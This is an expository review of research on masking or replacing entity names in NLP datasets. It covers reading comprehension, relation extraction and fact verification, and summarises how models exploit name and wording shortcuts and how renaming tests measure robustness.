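The parser was the only method that explicitly looked for relations, and a method that measured the distance between words easily outperformed it. One question said that Tom Hanks "is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown". The article called Hanks good friends with "Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". The parser missed both relations, while the distance method found the answer from the words that the question and article shared. The parser's failure is better evidence of the limits of parsers at the time than of whether relations are useful, but the distance method's success shows how many questions could be answered by matching words.

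### A simple classifier and a hundred questions read by hand

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) built a classifier that ranks the markers in an article by eight kinds of feature. These include how often the marker occurs, where it first occurs, whether the words beside it match those beside the blank, and how near it is to the question's other words. None of the features combines facts from different sentences. The classifier scored 67.9% on CNN, higher than any of the 2015 networks, and 68.3% on the Daily Mail, just below the Attentive Reader.

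They then removed one kind of feature at a time. Without the feature that compared neighbouring words, accuracy on the CNN development questions fell from 67.1% to 60.5%. Without the frequency feature, it fell to 63.7%. Removing the only feature that compared grammatical structure lowered accuracy by just 1.5 points, but the features overlap, so another one may have made up for part of its loss.

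Chen and colleagues also improved the Attentive Reader, and their version scored 72.7% on CNN and 76.0% on the Daily Mail. To see what a system had to do to reach these scores, they sorted 100 randomly chosen CNN questions by hand and checked which ones each system answered correctly.

| What the question involved | Questions | Classifier correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words beside the blank and beside the answer | 13 | 13 | 13 |
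| A paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| A partial clue, such as a shared word or concept | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty entity linking | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or too hard for a person | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Of the 75 questions with a recoverable answer, 73 needed at most one relevant sentence. The network's advantage over the classifier came mostly from recognising paraphrases, which is a linguistic skill but doesn't require a long chain of reasoning. The other 25 questions limit accuracy to about 75%, apart from lucky guesses, and an average of five of Chen and colleagues' networks reached 77.6% on the CNN test set. Because the sample is small, with 8 faulty links in 100 questions, the true share of questions with faulty links could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

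The faulty links come from the masking procedure. In one of these questions, a rapper cancels a show for ent280, while in the article ent246 cancelled a show for ent249. Ent280 and ent249 stand for the same group, but the anonymised text gives no sign of this. Hermann and colleagues had found a similar case, in which the software gave "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" different markers. The network's answer was one marker, and the answer key listed the other. A reader who could see the names and knew that they belong to one person would have had no difficulty.

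Masking also contributed to the ambiguous questions. One was about where a car bomb had gone off near a police vehicle, "in X". The answer key had the city's marker and the network chose the province's. A reader who sees only numbers has little basis for choosing between them.

Masking names blocked outside knowledge but did not make the task demand more reasoning, because the number of steps a question requires depends on how someone wrote it. A bullet point condenses something the article states, often in a single sentence, so it's usually enough to find that sentence and match it to the question. Consistent markers help with the search, because ent212 in the question also appears in the passage. The rule "choose the marker whose neighbours most resemble the blank's neighbours" gives the corresponding answer under any renaming. If f is the rule and π is a renaming, then f(π(x)) = π(f(x)),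 so shuffling the markers does not discourage a model from learning the rule.

Chen and colleagues also found that renumbering the markers in order of first appearance raised accuracy to 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail, and made training faster. A low number then meant an early mention, which is a useful cue in news. The gain may also have come from the network training on the low numbers more often, since every article then used them.

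### Guessing without the article

The narrower aim of the masking was to stop networks from answering by name alone. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested this in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* by training a network on data in which either the question or the passage carried no useful information. On CNN, the network scored 77.8% with both, 38.3% with only the passage and 25.6% with only the question. On Who-did-What, a set of news questions that keeps people's names, it scored 69.1% with both, 50.6% with only the passage and 50.0% with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that networks memorise facts about particular people, which would justify anonymising CNN.

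However, the comparison makes masking look more effective than it is. A random guess is right nearly 30% of the time on Who-did-What, where a question has 3.5 candidates on average, but only about 4% of the time on CNN, where an article has about 26 entities. The questions in the two datasets also come from different kinds of text.

Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016) ran a cleaner experiment in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, masking the names within one dataset, Who-did-What, and using Chen and colleagues' network. With the names masked, the score on a test from the same source rose from 45.8% to 64.5%. It should have fallen if names had mainly served as a shortcut.

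Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gain. With the names masked, the network has to learn output vectors for only a few markers instead of thousands of names. The markers also show where each candidate occurs and which mentions refer to the same entity, so the network doesn't have to work this out itself. To test this, they built another network that read the original names, with a tag at every mention of a candidate, and had only five possible outputs. It scored 64.4%, so hiding the names was unnecessary for the gain. When an experiment compares masked with unmasked text, an improvement that comes from entity linking can easily be mistaken for an effect of masking.

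### How a network attaches properties to a marker

Although the questions demanded little reasoning, the networks did learn to handle names whose only meaning came from the article. Wang and colleagues investigated how. Chen and colleagues' network computes a vector hₜ for each position t in the article, and gives that position a weight αₜ according to how well hₜ fits the question. Each marker c has a vector e(c) of its own, and the network chooses the marker with the highest value of

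score(c) = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ · e(c)).

Wang and colleagues proposed that hₜ has two parts, one representing a property and the other identifying an entity. In the Clarkson article, the vector at ent193 would ideally combine "a producer who suffered an attack" with "ent193". How well the question matched the first part would determine αₜ, while the marker's own vector would match the second part. If a reshuffle turned ent193 into ent7, only the second part would change. This division wasn't built into the network, so it would have had to arise in training.

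Their measurements on CNN support the idea. The product hₜ · e(c) averaged 10.66 where a marker occurs and −0.57 everywhere else, and it had fallen to 2.32 just one word away from a mention. The question's vector had almost no overlap with the markers' vectors (average cosine −0.03), as one would expect if it described a property without specifying the entity. Its cosine with the vectors at entity mentions averaged 0.22.

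The evidence for the pointer is strong, because the gap between 10.66 and −0.57 is several times the spread of either set of values. The evidence for the property is weaker, because a cosine of 0.22 shows only some match between question and mention, and the "property" could be little more than a blend of the neighbouring words. That would fit with Chen and colleagues' finding that one sentence is usually enough. So masking taught the network to treat a name as a variable, but the information it attaches to that variable could still be fairly shallow.

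*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied the same ability in nine much larger language models, using ten tasks that require keeping track of which entity goes with which fact. The models retrieve an entity partly by its position in the text, but this works poorly for entities in the middle, so other mechanisms are needed to identify those more precisely.

### Renaming entities at test time

Another approach leaves the training text alone and changes the names only in the test. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, trained models on ordinary questions and then renamed the person, organisation or place that was the answer, throughout the passage and the question. The new names came from three sources:

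- other answers in the same test set, which are familiar kinds of name attached to the wrong entity;
- databases of real names, such as US statistics on first names and surnames;
- random strings as long as the original, such as "Uqlcs".

The drop in score depended heavily on the training data. On SQuAD, whose questions people wrote about specific passages, the language model BERT fell from 81.2% to 78.8% when names were replaced with others from a database. On TriviaQA it fell from 73.4% to 50.4%. TriviaQA pairs questions with web pages that contain the answer's name, without checking that the page supports the answer. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such pairs can't reliably learn to read for evidence, so it learns associations with names. Some of the loss may instead come from questions that no reader could answer after the renaming, because the page lacks the evidence.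 The software also made renaming errors. In a check of 30 TriviaQA items about people, it replaced every mention correctly in only 86.7% of them.

RoBERTa and SpanBERT are successors of BERT. RoBERTa was trained for longer on more text, while SpanBERT was trained to fill in whole missing phrases instead of scattered word fragments. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA and on SearchQA, which has the same loose pairing of questions and pages.

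| Name of the answer | RoBERTa, SearchQA | SpanBERT, SearchQA | RoBERTa, TriviaQA | SpanBERT, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 73.2% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| From the same test set | 60.7% | 60.3% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| From databases | 54.0% | 57.9% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| Random string | 21.0% | 41.5% | 35.6% | 51.9% |

Replacing the original names in the test set with other familiar names prevents a model from using what it learned about the original entities. This lowers the scores of both RoBERTa and SpanBERT by about 13 points on SearchQA and 11 on TriviaQA. When random strings replace the familiar names, RoBERTa loses about twice as many further points as SpanBERT. SpanBERT therefore depends on knowledge about entities as much as RoBERTa does, but performs better with unfamiliar names. A test that used only random strings would not have separated these two effects.

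Yan and colleagues then tried to make SpanBERT more robust by training it further on its original text. Half of the time they hid an entity's name for the model to fill in, and otherwise they hid random phrases. With database names, accuracy on SearchQA rose from 57.9% to 59.3%. With random strings, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 51.9% to 55.5%. Some of the gains were not statistically significant, and accuracy on SQuAD fell slightly. This masking has almost the opposite purpose to anonymisation, because the model has to predict the hidden names. That gives it more practice with names and probably helps it recognise unfamiliar ones.

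In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) put African names into SQuAD 2.0, where most of the common place names are European or American. The scores of three large models fell by between 1.5 and 3.9 points, similar to the small drops that Yan and colleagues found on SQuAD.

Tests of 2026 models have mixed results. *STAGE* (2026) tests models on questions about 151 film screenplays and includes a version with consistently changed names. Renaming had small and uncertain effects on accuracy, while removing the screenplay lowered it by 41.7 to 51.6 points. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, found larger effects with questions about veiled insults in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. After consistent renaming, Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9% to 58.2%, and three other models lost 3.5 to 3.8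 points.

The difference may lie in the questions. The questions in *STAGE* are about developments shown in the scenes, whereas the meaning of a veiled insult is unstated, and a model that has read about a famous drama may remember what a character intended. Kang and colleagues also trained a small model on expert explanations of the dialogue, with the original names in place. Its accuracy was 63.4% before renaming and 64.1% after, so it apparently learned to rely on the dialogue without name masking.

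## Extracting relations from sentences with the names removed

In relation extraction, a model receives a sentence with two marked entities and predicts which relation the sentence states between them. Because the answer is a label such as "founder" or "parent", rather than one of the hidden names as in the news questions, hiding both names never hides the answer.

A model can use the names as a shortcut, guessing "founder" from "Bill Gates" and "Microsoft" much as an image model can guess "riding" from "man" and "horse".

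### TACRED and its scoring

Most of the experiments use TACRED, a set of 106,264 English examples that Alt, Hübner and Hennig (2019) describe in *Improving Relation Extraction by Pre-trained Language Representations*. Each example marks a subject, which is a person or organisation, and an object of one of 16 types, such as date, location or title. In "The measure included Aerolineas's domestic subsidiary, Austral", the subject is Aerolineas, the object is Austral and the label is "subsidiaries".

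There are 42 labels, one of which is "no relation". It is the right answer for 79.5% of the examples, so a model that always gave it would have high accuracy. Researchers therefore report F1, which combines precision P, the share of the relations a model reports that are correct, with recall R, the share of the actual relations that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

"No relation" doesn't count as a reported relation, so a model that always chose it would score zero. The F1 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

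### Names without sentences and sentences without names

Han, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, compared three inputs: the full sentence, the sentence with both names masked, and the two names alone. For two of their four datasets, they report the area under the curve, which summarises precision and recall across confidence thresholds.

| Dataset and measure | Full sentence | Names masked | Names only |
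|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki80, accuracy | 86.1% | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| TACRED, F1 | 66.6 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| NYT-10, area under the curve | 0.349 | 0.216 | 0.185 |
| Wiki-Distant, area under the curve | 0.222 | 0.145 | 0.173 |

On Wiki80 and Wiki-Distant, the names alone were more useful than everything else in the sentence.

The labels explain much of why names alone did well on Wiki-Distant. Software created them by distant supervision, which looks up each pair of entities in a knowledge base and assigns the relation recorded there to every sentence that mentions both entities. If the knowledge base lists Gates as the founder of Microsoft, "Bill Gates retired from Microsoft" gets the label "founder". The label doesn't depend on the sentence's wording, so a model that relies on the names follows the same rule as the software. NYT-10 was also labeled this way, but 79% of its examples have no relation,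 compared with 48% in Wiki-Distant, which may be why names alone did less well on NYT-10.

Wiki80 labels every pair of entities with one of 80 relations and has no "no relation" label, so a model only has to guess the most likely relation. In TACRED, a model must also decide whether the sentence states a relation at all, and the names give little information about that.

The result on Wiki80 is fragile, though. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, also tested BERT on this dataset and found the opposite, with masked sentences scoring higher (81.0%) than names alone (78.1%). They marked subject and object differently, which may have made their masked sentences easier to interpret. Still, 78.1% is very high for choosing among 80 labels without seeing the sentence.

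### What a name contributes

Peng and colleagues tested five kinds of input on TACRED to separate an entity's type from its identity. The table gives F1 scores for BERT and an older convolutional network.

| Input | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with names | 54.7 | 68.3 |
| Sentence with types in place of names | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| Sentence with only "subject" and "object" marked | 44.1 | 57.0 |
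| Names only | 43.4 | 46.6 |
| Types only | 29.5 | 27.7 |

Removing the names lowered BERT's score by 11.3 points, and adding type tags restored all of them. The type of a name is legitimate evidence. For example, TACRED has separate labels for living in a country and living in a state or province. In the sentence "she was transferred to Camp Hope, Iraq", a reader can't choose between these labels without seeing "Iraq" or its type.

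Results on ChemProt, a biomedical dataset, support this account. BERT scored 79.2 with names and 77.7 without them. The entities are chemicals and proteins, so a name presumably adds little information about type beyond what the sentence already provides.

However, replacing names with type tags would still leave the types themselves as a shortcut. Types can rule out relations, but they can't show that the sentence states one. *Entity or Relation Embeddings?* (Mtumbuka and Schockaert, 2023) describes a sentence about Asia Bibi, whom a court in the Pakistani province of Punjab sentenced to hang. The correct label is "no relation", but a standard model predicted that she lived in Punjab, apparently because the sentence contained a person and a province. About 70% of that model's errors involved confusing "no relation" with some relation.

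The standard model bases its answer on the vectors it computes at the two entities. Mtumbuka and Schockaert suspected that these vectors mostly represent entity types. They first improved the model by adding a vector for the relation, then replaced its entity vectors with ones from a separate model that had learned entity types but nothing about relations. The score on TACRED rose only from 78.5 to 78.9, so the original entity vectors contributed little beyond type, at least once the model had a relation vector.

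A model's memory of particular entities is harder to measure. In Peng and colleagues' test, a model given only the names scored 18.9 points higher than one given only the entity types, but memory doesn't account for all of that gap. A name can reveal a finer type than the tag does, for instance that an organisation is a parliament. A resemblance between two names can also be a clue to the relation. In one example, a boy appears as both "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw", and the correct label is "alternate names". BERT missed the relation when both names were replaced with identical person tags.

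Some of BERT's errors suggest that it memorized which relations went with which names. Given "Although her family was from Arkansas, she was born in Washington state", it predicted that she lived in Washington. The only state relation Washington had appeared with in the training data was residence. BERT also missed Bank of America's purchase of another company, and that bank had appeared in training only in examples with no relation. BERT's total score was almost the same with names as with type tags, so what it had learned about particular entities seems to have hurt about as often as it helped.

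Peng and colleagues also examined a sample of the mistakes that BERT made only when the names were removed. In 42% of them, the sentence expressed the relation clearly and the model still missed it. In 31%, even a person couldn't have identified the relation without the names, and in 27% the sentence had become ambiguous, as with Camp Hope. Masking had therefore removed necessary evidence in more than half of the cases. Peng and colleagues suspect that in the other 42%, the model had relied on a shallow cue from the names. Memory of the named entities could explain at most that 42%, because in some of these cases the model may have needed only the entities' types.

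### Four masks for the training sentences

Alt and colleagues tried four masks on TACRED, using a model they built on OpenAI's first GPT. The table shows the Aerolineas sentence with each mask applied and gives scores on the validation set.

| Mask | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Aerolineas's domestic subsidiary, Austral | 69.5 | 58.1 | 63.3 |
| Redaction | X's domestic subsidiary, X | 56.9 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
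| Role | SUBJECT's domestic subsidiary, OBJECT | 63.8 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| Type | ORGANISATION's domestic subsidiary, ORGANISATION | 68.8 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| Type and role | SUBJECT-ORGANISATION's domestic subsidiary, OBJECT-ORGANISATION | 68.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 |

After redaction, the input doesn't show whether the question is about Aerolineas's subsidiary or Austral's parent. Marking which entity is the subject and which is the object adds 5.1 points to redaction but only 1.0 to type tags, probably because the types often indicate the roles already. For example, if one entity is a person and the other a date, the person must be the subject.

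The model did better with type and role tags than with the names themselves. Its score on the test set rose from 62.8 to 67.4, and nearly all of the gain on the validation set was in recall. Alt and colleagues conclude that the unmasked model had overfit to particular names. But the tags also add information by explicitly labeling each entity's type.

Their experiments with pretraining help separate these two effects. Without pretraining on ordinary text, a model scored 43.3 with names, 41.6 with redaction and 64.2 with type and role tags. Compared with redaction, names added 1.7 points and tags added more than 20. After pretraining, names added 12.3 points and the tags' advantage over names fell to 4.7. In Peng and colleagues' test with BERT, type tags scored only 0.3 points higher than names. A large part of the apparent benefit of hiding names therefore came from supplying types, and models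 that have learned the types from pretraining gain little from the tags.

Alt and colleagues also used SemEval 2010 Task 8, a dataset whose entities are mostly common nouns. In "The key was in a chest", the relation is "content and container". Redacting the nouns in the training data lowered the score from 87.1 to 79.1. Earlier researchers had scored 65.1 using only the two nouns, but that score is weak evidence of a shortcut, because being a container is part of what "chest" means.

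### Training with blanks

The masks above apply to sentences that people have labelled. Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues (2019), in *Matching the Blanks*, used masking to learn about relations from unlabelled text. They assumed that two passages which mention the same pair of entities probably express the same relation. Their model turns each passage r into a vector f(r), and gives the probability that two passages match as

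p(match) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(r) · f(r′))).

(The minus sign is missing from the formula in the paper.) Training raises this probability for passages about the same pair and lowers it for others.

With the names in place, the model could do this perfectly by comparing names and would learn nothing about relations. Baldini Soares and colleagues therefore replaced each name with a blank 70% of the time. If the replacements are independent, the probabilities for one passage are:

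- both names remain: 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%
- one name remains: 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%
- no name remains: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

The paper is inconsistent about this number. It first defines α as the probability that a name stays, which would reverse the 9% and the 49%, but later gives 0.7 as the probability of a blank, which is also how Peng and colleagues use it.

A model can use a name to match two passages only if the name is left unmasked in both, which happens with probability 0.3² = 9%. With two names, the probability that at least one is left unmasked in both passages is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. Even then, the name is weak evidence of a match, because many of the non-matching passages in the training data also share one entity. In one example, two passages are about Brian Kernighan and the book *Software Tools*, while a third mentions Kernighan and Unix.

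The same example shows a weakness of the method. Only one of the two matching passages states that Kernighan published the book. The other describes the influence of the *Software Tools* series and mentions one of Kernighan's programs. The model must still treat them as expressing the same relation, so it may learn to match topics instead of relations.

Baldini Soares and colleagues kept some names because they wanted the model to cope with later tasks, which contain no blanks. Peng and colleagues add that a model that never sees names in this stage can't learn entity types from them.

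Peng and colleagues changed what counts as a match. In their version, two passages match if the knowledge base Wikidata records the same relation for both pairs, as it does for SpaceX and Elon Musk and for Microsoft and Bill Gates. The model has to pick the matching passage B for passage A from among N others, and training minimises

−log [ exp(a · b) / (exp(a · b) + Σᵢ exp(a · bᵢ)) ],

where a and b are the vectors of the matching passages and b₁ to b_N those of the others. Matching passages now usually have different names, so comparing names helps less even when no blanks hide them. The labels are noisy, since a sentence about Musk answering reporters at SpaceX would also count as an example of "founded by".

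To compare the methods, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned each resulting model on either all of TACRED or 1% of it. The table gives the F1 scores.

| TACRED data used | Input | BERT | Matching the same pair | Matching the same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Sentence with names | 21.1 | 30.4 | 48.5 |
| 1% | Names masked | 16.7 | 23.1 | 39.3 |
| 1% | Names only | 22.0 | 30.8 | 35.0 |
| 100% | Sentence with names | 68.3 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
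| 100% | Names masked | 57.0 | 58.1 | 59.3 |
| 100% | Names only | 46.6 | 43.3 | 45.0 |

With few training examples, matching relations helps a lot. The score on masked sentences more than doubled, so the model had learned something about how English expresses relations. But the names-only score rose by 13 points, so the training had also made the model better at guessing from names, which Peng and colleagues attribute to better knowledge of types. With all of TACRED, most of the gain disappears.

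None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the blanks, because plain BERT lacked both the extra training and the masking. Mtumbuka and Schockaert came closer. In a similar stage of training, they compared masking nothing with masking whole names, only the main word of each name, or random tokens from anywhere in the text, each at a rate of 15%. Masking random tokens gave the best results.

This counts only partly against the idea that names need special treatment. A rate of 15% leaves most names visible, whereas Baldini Soares and colleagues hid 70% of them. Random masking also hides some names. Finally, a model can score better on an ordinary test by using names, so the masking that works best on that test may not work best when the names change.

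### Changing the names in the test

*How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) found that TACRED's 15,509 test examples have only 420 different names as subjects. One company, ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270 examples. With so much repetition, the ordinary test can't show how well a model handles unfamiliar names. The paper also found that more than 10% of the examples have wrong spans or types for their entities.

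ENTRED is a new test that modifies an existing one by removing faulty examples and replacing the names of people and organisations with others of the same type. The new names came from a list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations in Wikipedia. The F1 of LUKE, a model with special representations for entities, fell from 72.7 on the original test to 45.0 on ENTRED. IRE, another strong model, fell from 74.6 to 49.3.

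In one sentence, a staffing firm called Hollister Inc "lost 20 of its 85 employees". LUKE correctly identified 85 as the firm's number of employees. When the firm's name was replaced with "Yoruba Academy", LUKE answered that 85 was an alternative name for the firm. The wording around the name states the relation as clearly as before, so LUKE failed to use the sentence.

The overall drop is harder to interpret because ENTRED measures something close to worst-case performance. Wang, Hooi and colleagues kept drawing new names for the examples that a model still got right, up to 200 times. If a random name had a 1% chance of misleading the model, the chance that at least one of 200 would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

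In *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024) used four strategies to replace the subject, the object or both, drawing each replacement once. They illustrate the strategies with the sentence about Leonardo and the Mona Lisa. The table gives F1 when both entities are replaced.

| Replacement | Example | Average of all models | LUKE |
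|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Same role in the same relation | Michelangelo painted the Scream | 48.1 | 64.9 |
| Same type, from another relation | Barack Obama painted the Balloon Girl | 39.2 | 57.3 |
| Different type | Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall | 16.0 | 31.7 |
| Mask | A mask token in place of each name | 14.5 | 27.7 |

F1 fell from 68.0 on the standard test set to an average of 35.0 on the twelve altered sets, a relative loss of 48.5%. The altered sets contain only the 6,277 sentences in which both entities have Wikidata entries, so the choice of sentences may account for some of the loss.

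The first kind of replacement leaves the association between name and relation intact, since Michelangelo and Leonardo are both associated with "created". The second kind breaks that association but keeps the type, and lowers LUKE's score by another 7.6 points. Changing the type as well lowers it by 25.6 more. By this measure too, type matters much more than remembering which relation a name is associated with. LUKE scored 57.3 after a single draw of the same type, compared with 45.0 on ENTRED, which also suggests that the repeated drawing made a considerable difference.

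Nolano and colleagues infer instead that the models rely on the names themselves rather than the entities' types, because after a replacement the models often gave a label that didn't fit the new entities' types. However, most of these labels were "no relation", which the models chose more often whenever a sentence looked unusual. That is a reasonable answer to a sentence in which an aerospace company paints the Berlin Wall, and it doesn't show that a model ignores types.

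When names are masked only at test time, a model's score can fall because the mask symbol is unfamiliar as well as because the model relies on names. LUKE, trained on sentences with names, scored 27.7 on masked ones, while Peng and colleagues' BERT, trained on masked sentences, scored 57.0. One system scored zero because it uses rules about which entity types a relation allows, and a masked entity has no type.

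Masking helped on ENTRED, as expected. IRE with type tags scored 60.9 on TACRED and 61.3 on ENTRED, which was worse than the unmasked version on the original names but 12 points better on the new ones. Both scores are well below the 68.6 that Peng and colleagues' BERT reached with type tags, so the results depend a good deal on how researchers apply the mask.

CoRE, a method that leaves the names in the sentence, did better. It subtracts the prediction for the names alone from the prediction for the whole sentence, as Tang and colleagues did with object labels in pictures. With CoRE, IRE scored 74.7 on TACRED and 64.2 on ENTRED.

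### Blending a name with its neighbours

Masking removes the type along with the identity unless someone supplies tags. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, looked for a way to keep one and lose the other. In their causal account, a prediction Y depends on the text X and on the entities E, and E is also linked to X, because people write different things about different entities. To find the effect of the text alone, one can average over the entities:

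P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_E P(Y | X, E) P(E).

The expression do(X) means fixing the text regardless of whom such texts are usually about. For the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", GPT-3.5 chose "founder" over "visitor" as the relation. Replacing these names with those of many other people and companies, and averaging the predictions, should favour "visitor".

Running a large model on every possible name is impractical, so Wang, Mo and colleagues approximate the average in the input. They rely on the tendency of similar tokens to have similar vectors. The method works as follows:

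1. For each token of a name, find the three tokens with the nearest vectors.
2. During training, replace the token's vector with a random blend w₀e₀ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃, where e₀ is the original vector, e₁ to e₃ are its neighbours, and the weights are at least zero and add up to one.
3. When using the model, replace the vector with the centre of the region that these blends cover.

Ideally, blending Bill Gates with Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos would keep what they have in common, such as being people who run technology companies, and blur the link to Microsoft. But the method blends single tokens, and a token's neighbours may not correspond to similar people.

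The table compares this with other training methods. For relation extraction, the researchers used RoBERTa and report F1. For question answering, they used SpanBERT on TriviaQA, with Yan and colleagues' renamed answers as the second test, and report exact match scores.

| Names during training | TACRED | ENTRED | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1% | 63.1% |
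| Masked | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| Swapped for random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4% | 70.8% |
| Blended with neighbours | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0% | 72.2% |

Masking nearly closed the gap between the ENTRED and TACRED scores, but only by lowering the TACRED score, so a small gap is not by itself evidence of better reading. Blending raised the ENTRED score by 5.7 points, which is large compared with the variation between training runs, and barely lowered the TACRED score. On the renamed questions, the researchers combined blending with swapping names and gained 9.1 points over ordinary training. Most of that gain came from swapping, and the combination's 1.4-point advantage over swapping alone is within the variation between runs.

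Part of the benefit again comes from entity types. When the input also gave each entity's type, ordinary training scored 68.9 on ENTRED and blending scored 71.8, so the gain shrank from 5.7 to 2.9 points. CoRE scored 61.2 on ENTRED in this experiment, slightly less than ordinary training. Wang, Mo and colleagues point out that its designers meant it for data in which all labels are equally common, and that they tuned it on ordinary TACRED examples.

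Only OpenAI could alter the vectors inside GPT-3.5, so the researchers changed the prompt for that model instead. They replaced the two names with placeholders and stated that each placeholder could be any of three entities, such as Gates, Bezos or Jobs. They used a conflict test, which puts a pair of names in a sentence that expresses a different relation from the original one. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the comparison between prompts is still useful.

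GPT-3.5 scored 71.8 with the lists and 37.9 with bare placeholders. With placeholders it never gave the original pair's relation, so hiding the names had stopped parametric recall without enabling the model to read the sentence well. When the original subject and object were at the same position in their lists, the model gave the remembered relation much more often, apparently because it could match the two names again.

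## Judging whether evidence supports a claim

In relation extraction, a model identifies what a sentence states about two entities. A related task is judging whether one text supports another. In natural language inference, a model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In fact verification, a model similarly decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

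Names can be a shortcut in this task, since a model that has memorized a politician's birthplace can judge a claim about it without using the evidence. Two other well-documented shortcuts don't require names. A model can predict the answer from the claim's wording alone, or it can treat words shared by the claim and the evidence as a sign of support.

### Answering from the claim alone

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs. They saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the false sentence was that she was not taking money for them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often negated something to write the false sentence, added a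 purpose to write the uncertain one, and used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", to write the true one. As a result, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" indicate that a sentence is false, whatever the caption.

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" reports that a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses without the premises was right on 67.0% of SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more kinds of text, the classifier scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

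To see whether full models use the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that this model used the cues, although the hard examples may also be harder in other ways. It must have used the premise too, because a model that used only the wording of the hypothesis would do very badly on the hard examples.

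In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only network did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of these six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model that read both texts scored 80.6%.

The *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) seems to contradict these findings. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, trained on complete MultiNLI pairs, scored about 35% when the researchers deleted the premises from the test, no better than always guessing the most common label. The paper takes this as a sign that these models don't exploit the wording of the hypothesis. However, a missing premise is unfamiliar to a model trained on pairs, so the model may default to one label in that case and still rely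 on "nobody" when a premise is present.

The same shortcut exists in FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone and got 61.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in claims labeled "refutes". Researchers have also used FEVER to test language models pretrained without names.

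BERT could also have learned some of the facts in pretraining. To estimate how much such knowledge helps, Schuster and colleagues trained a smaller claim-only network twice. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors, which carry some knowledge of the world, and 54.1% with random ones, so the pretrained vectors added only about three points. The network may still have relied on names, because even with random vectors it can learn from FEVER that a certain name tends to go with a certain label.

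Reading the evidence does improve a model's score on FEVER. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 88.9% with the evidence and 61.5% without it. On two other datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the claim alone gave better results than the claim with its accompanying text.

Schuster and colleagues then built a symmetric test of 956 pairs, in which every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. For example, the claims that Tim Roth is an English actor and that he is an American actor each appear with his real biography and with an altered one that calls him American. A model that relies only on the claim's wording gets half of these four pairs right, and so does one that relies only on remembering Roth's nationality. BERT scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs but 58.3% on the symmetric ones.

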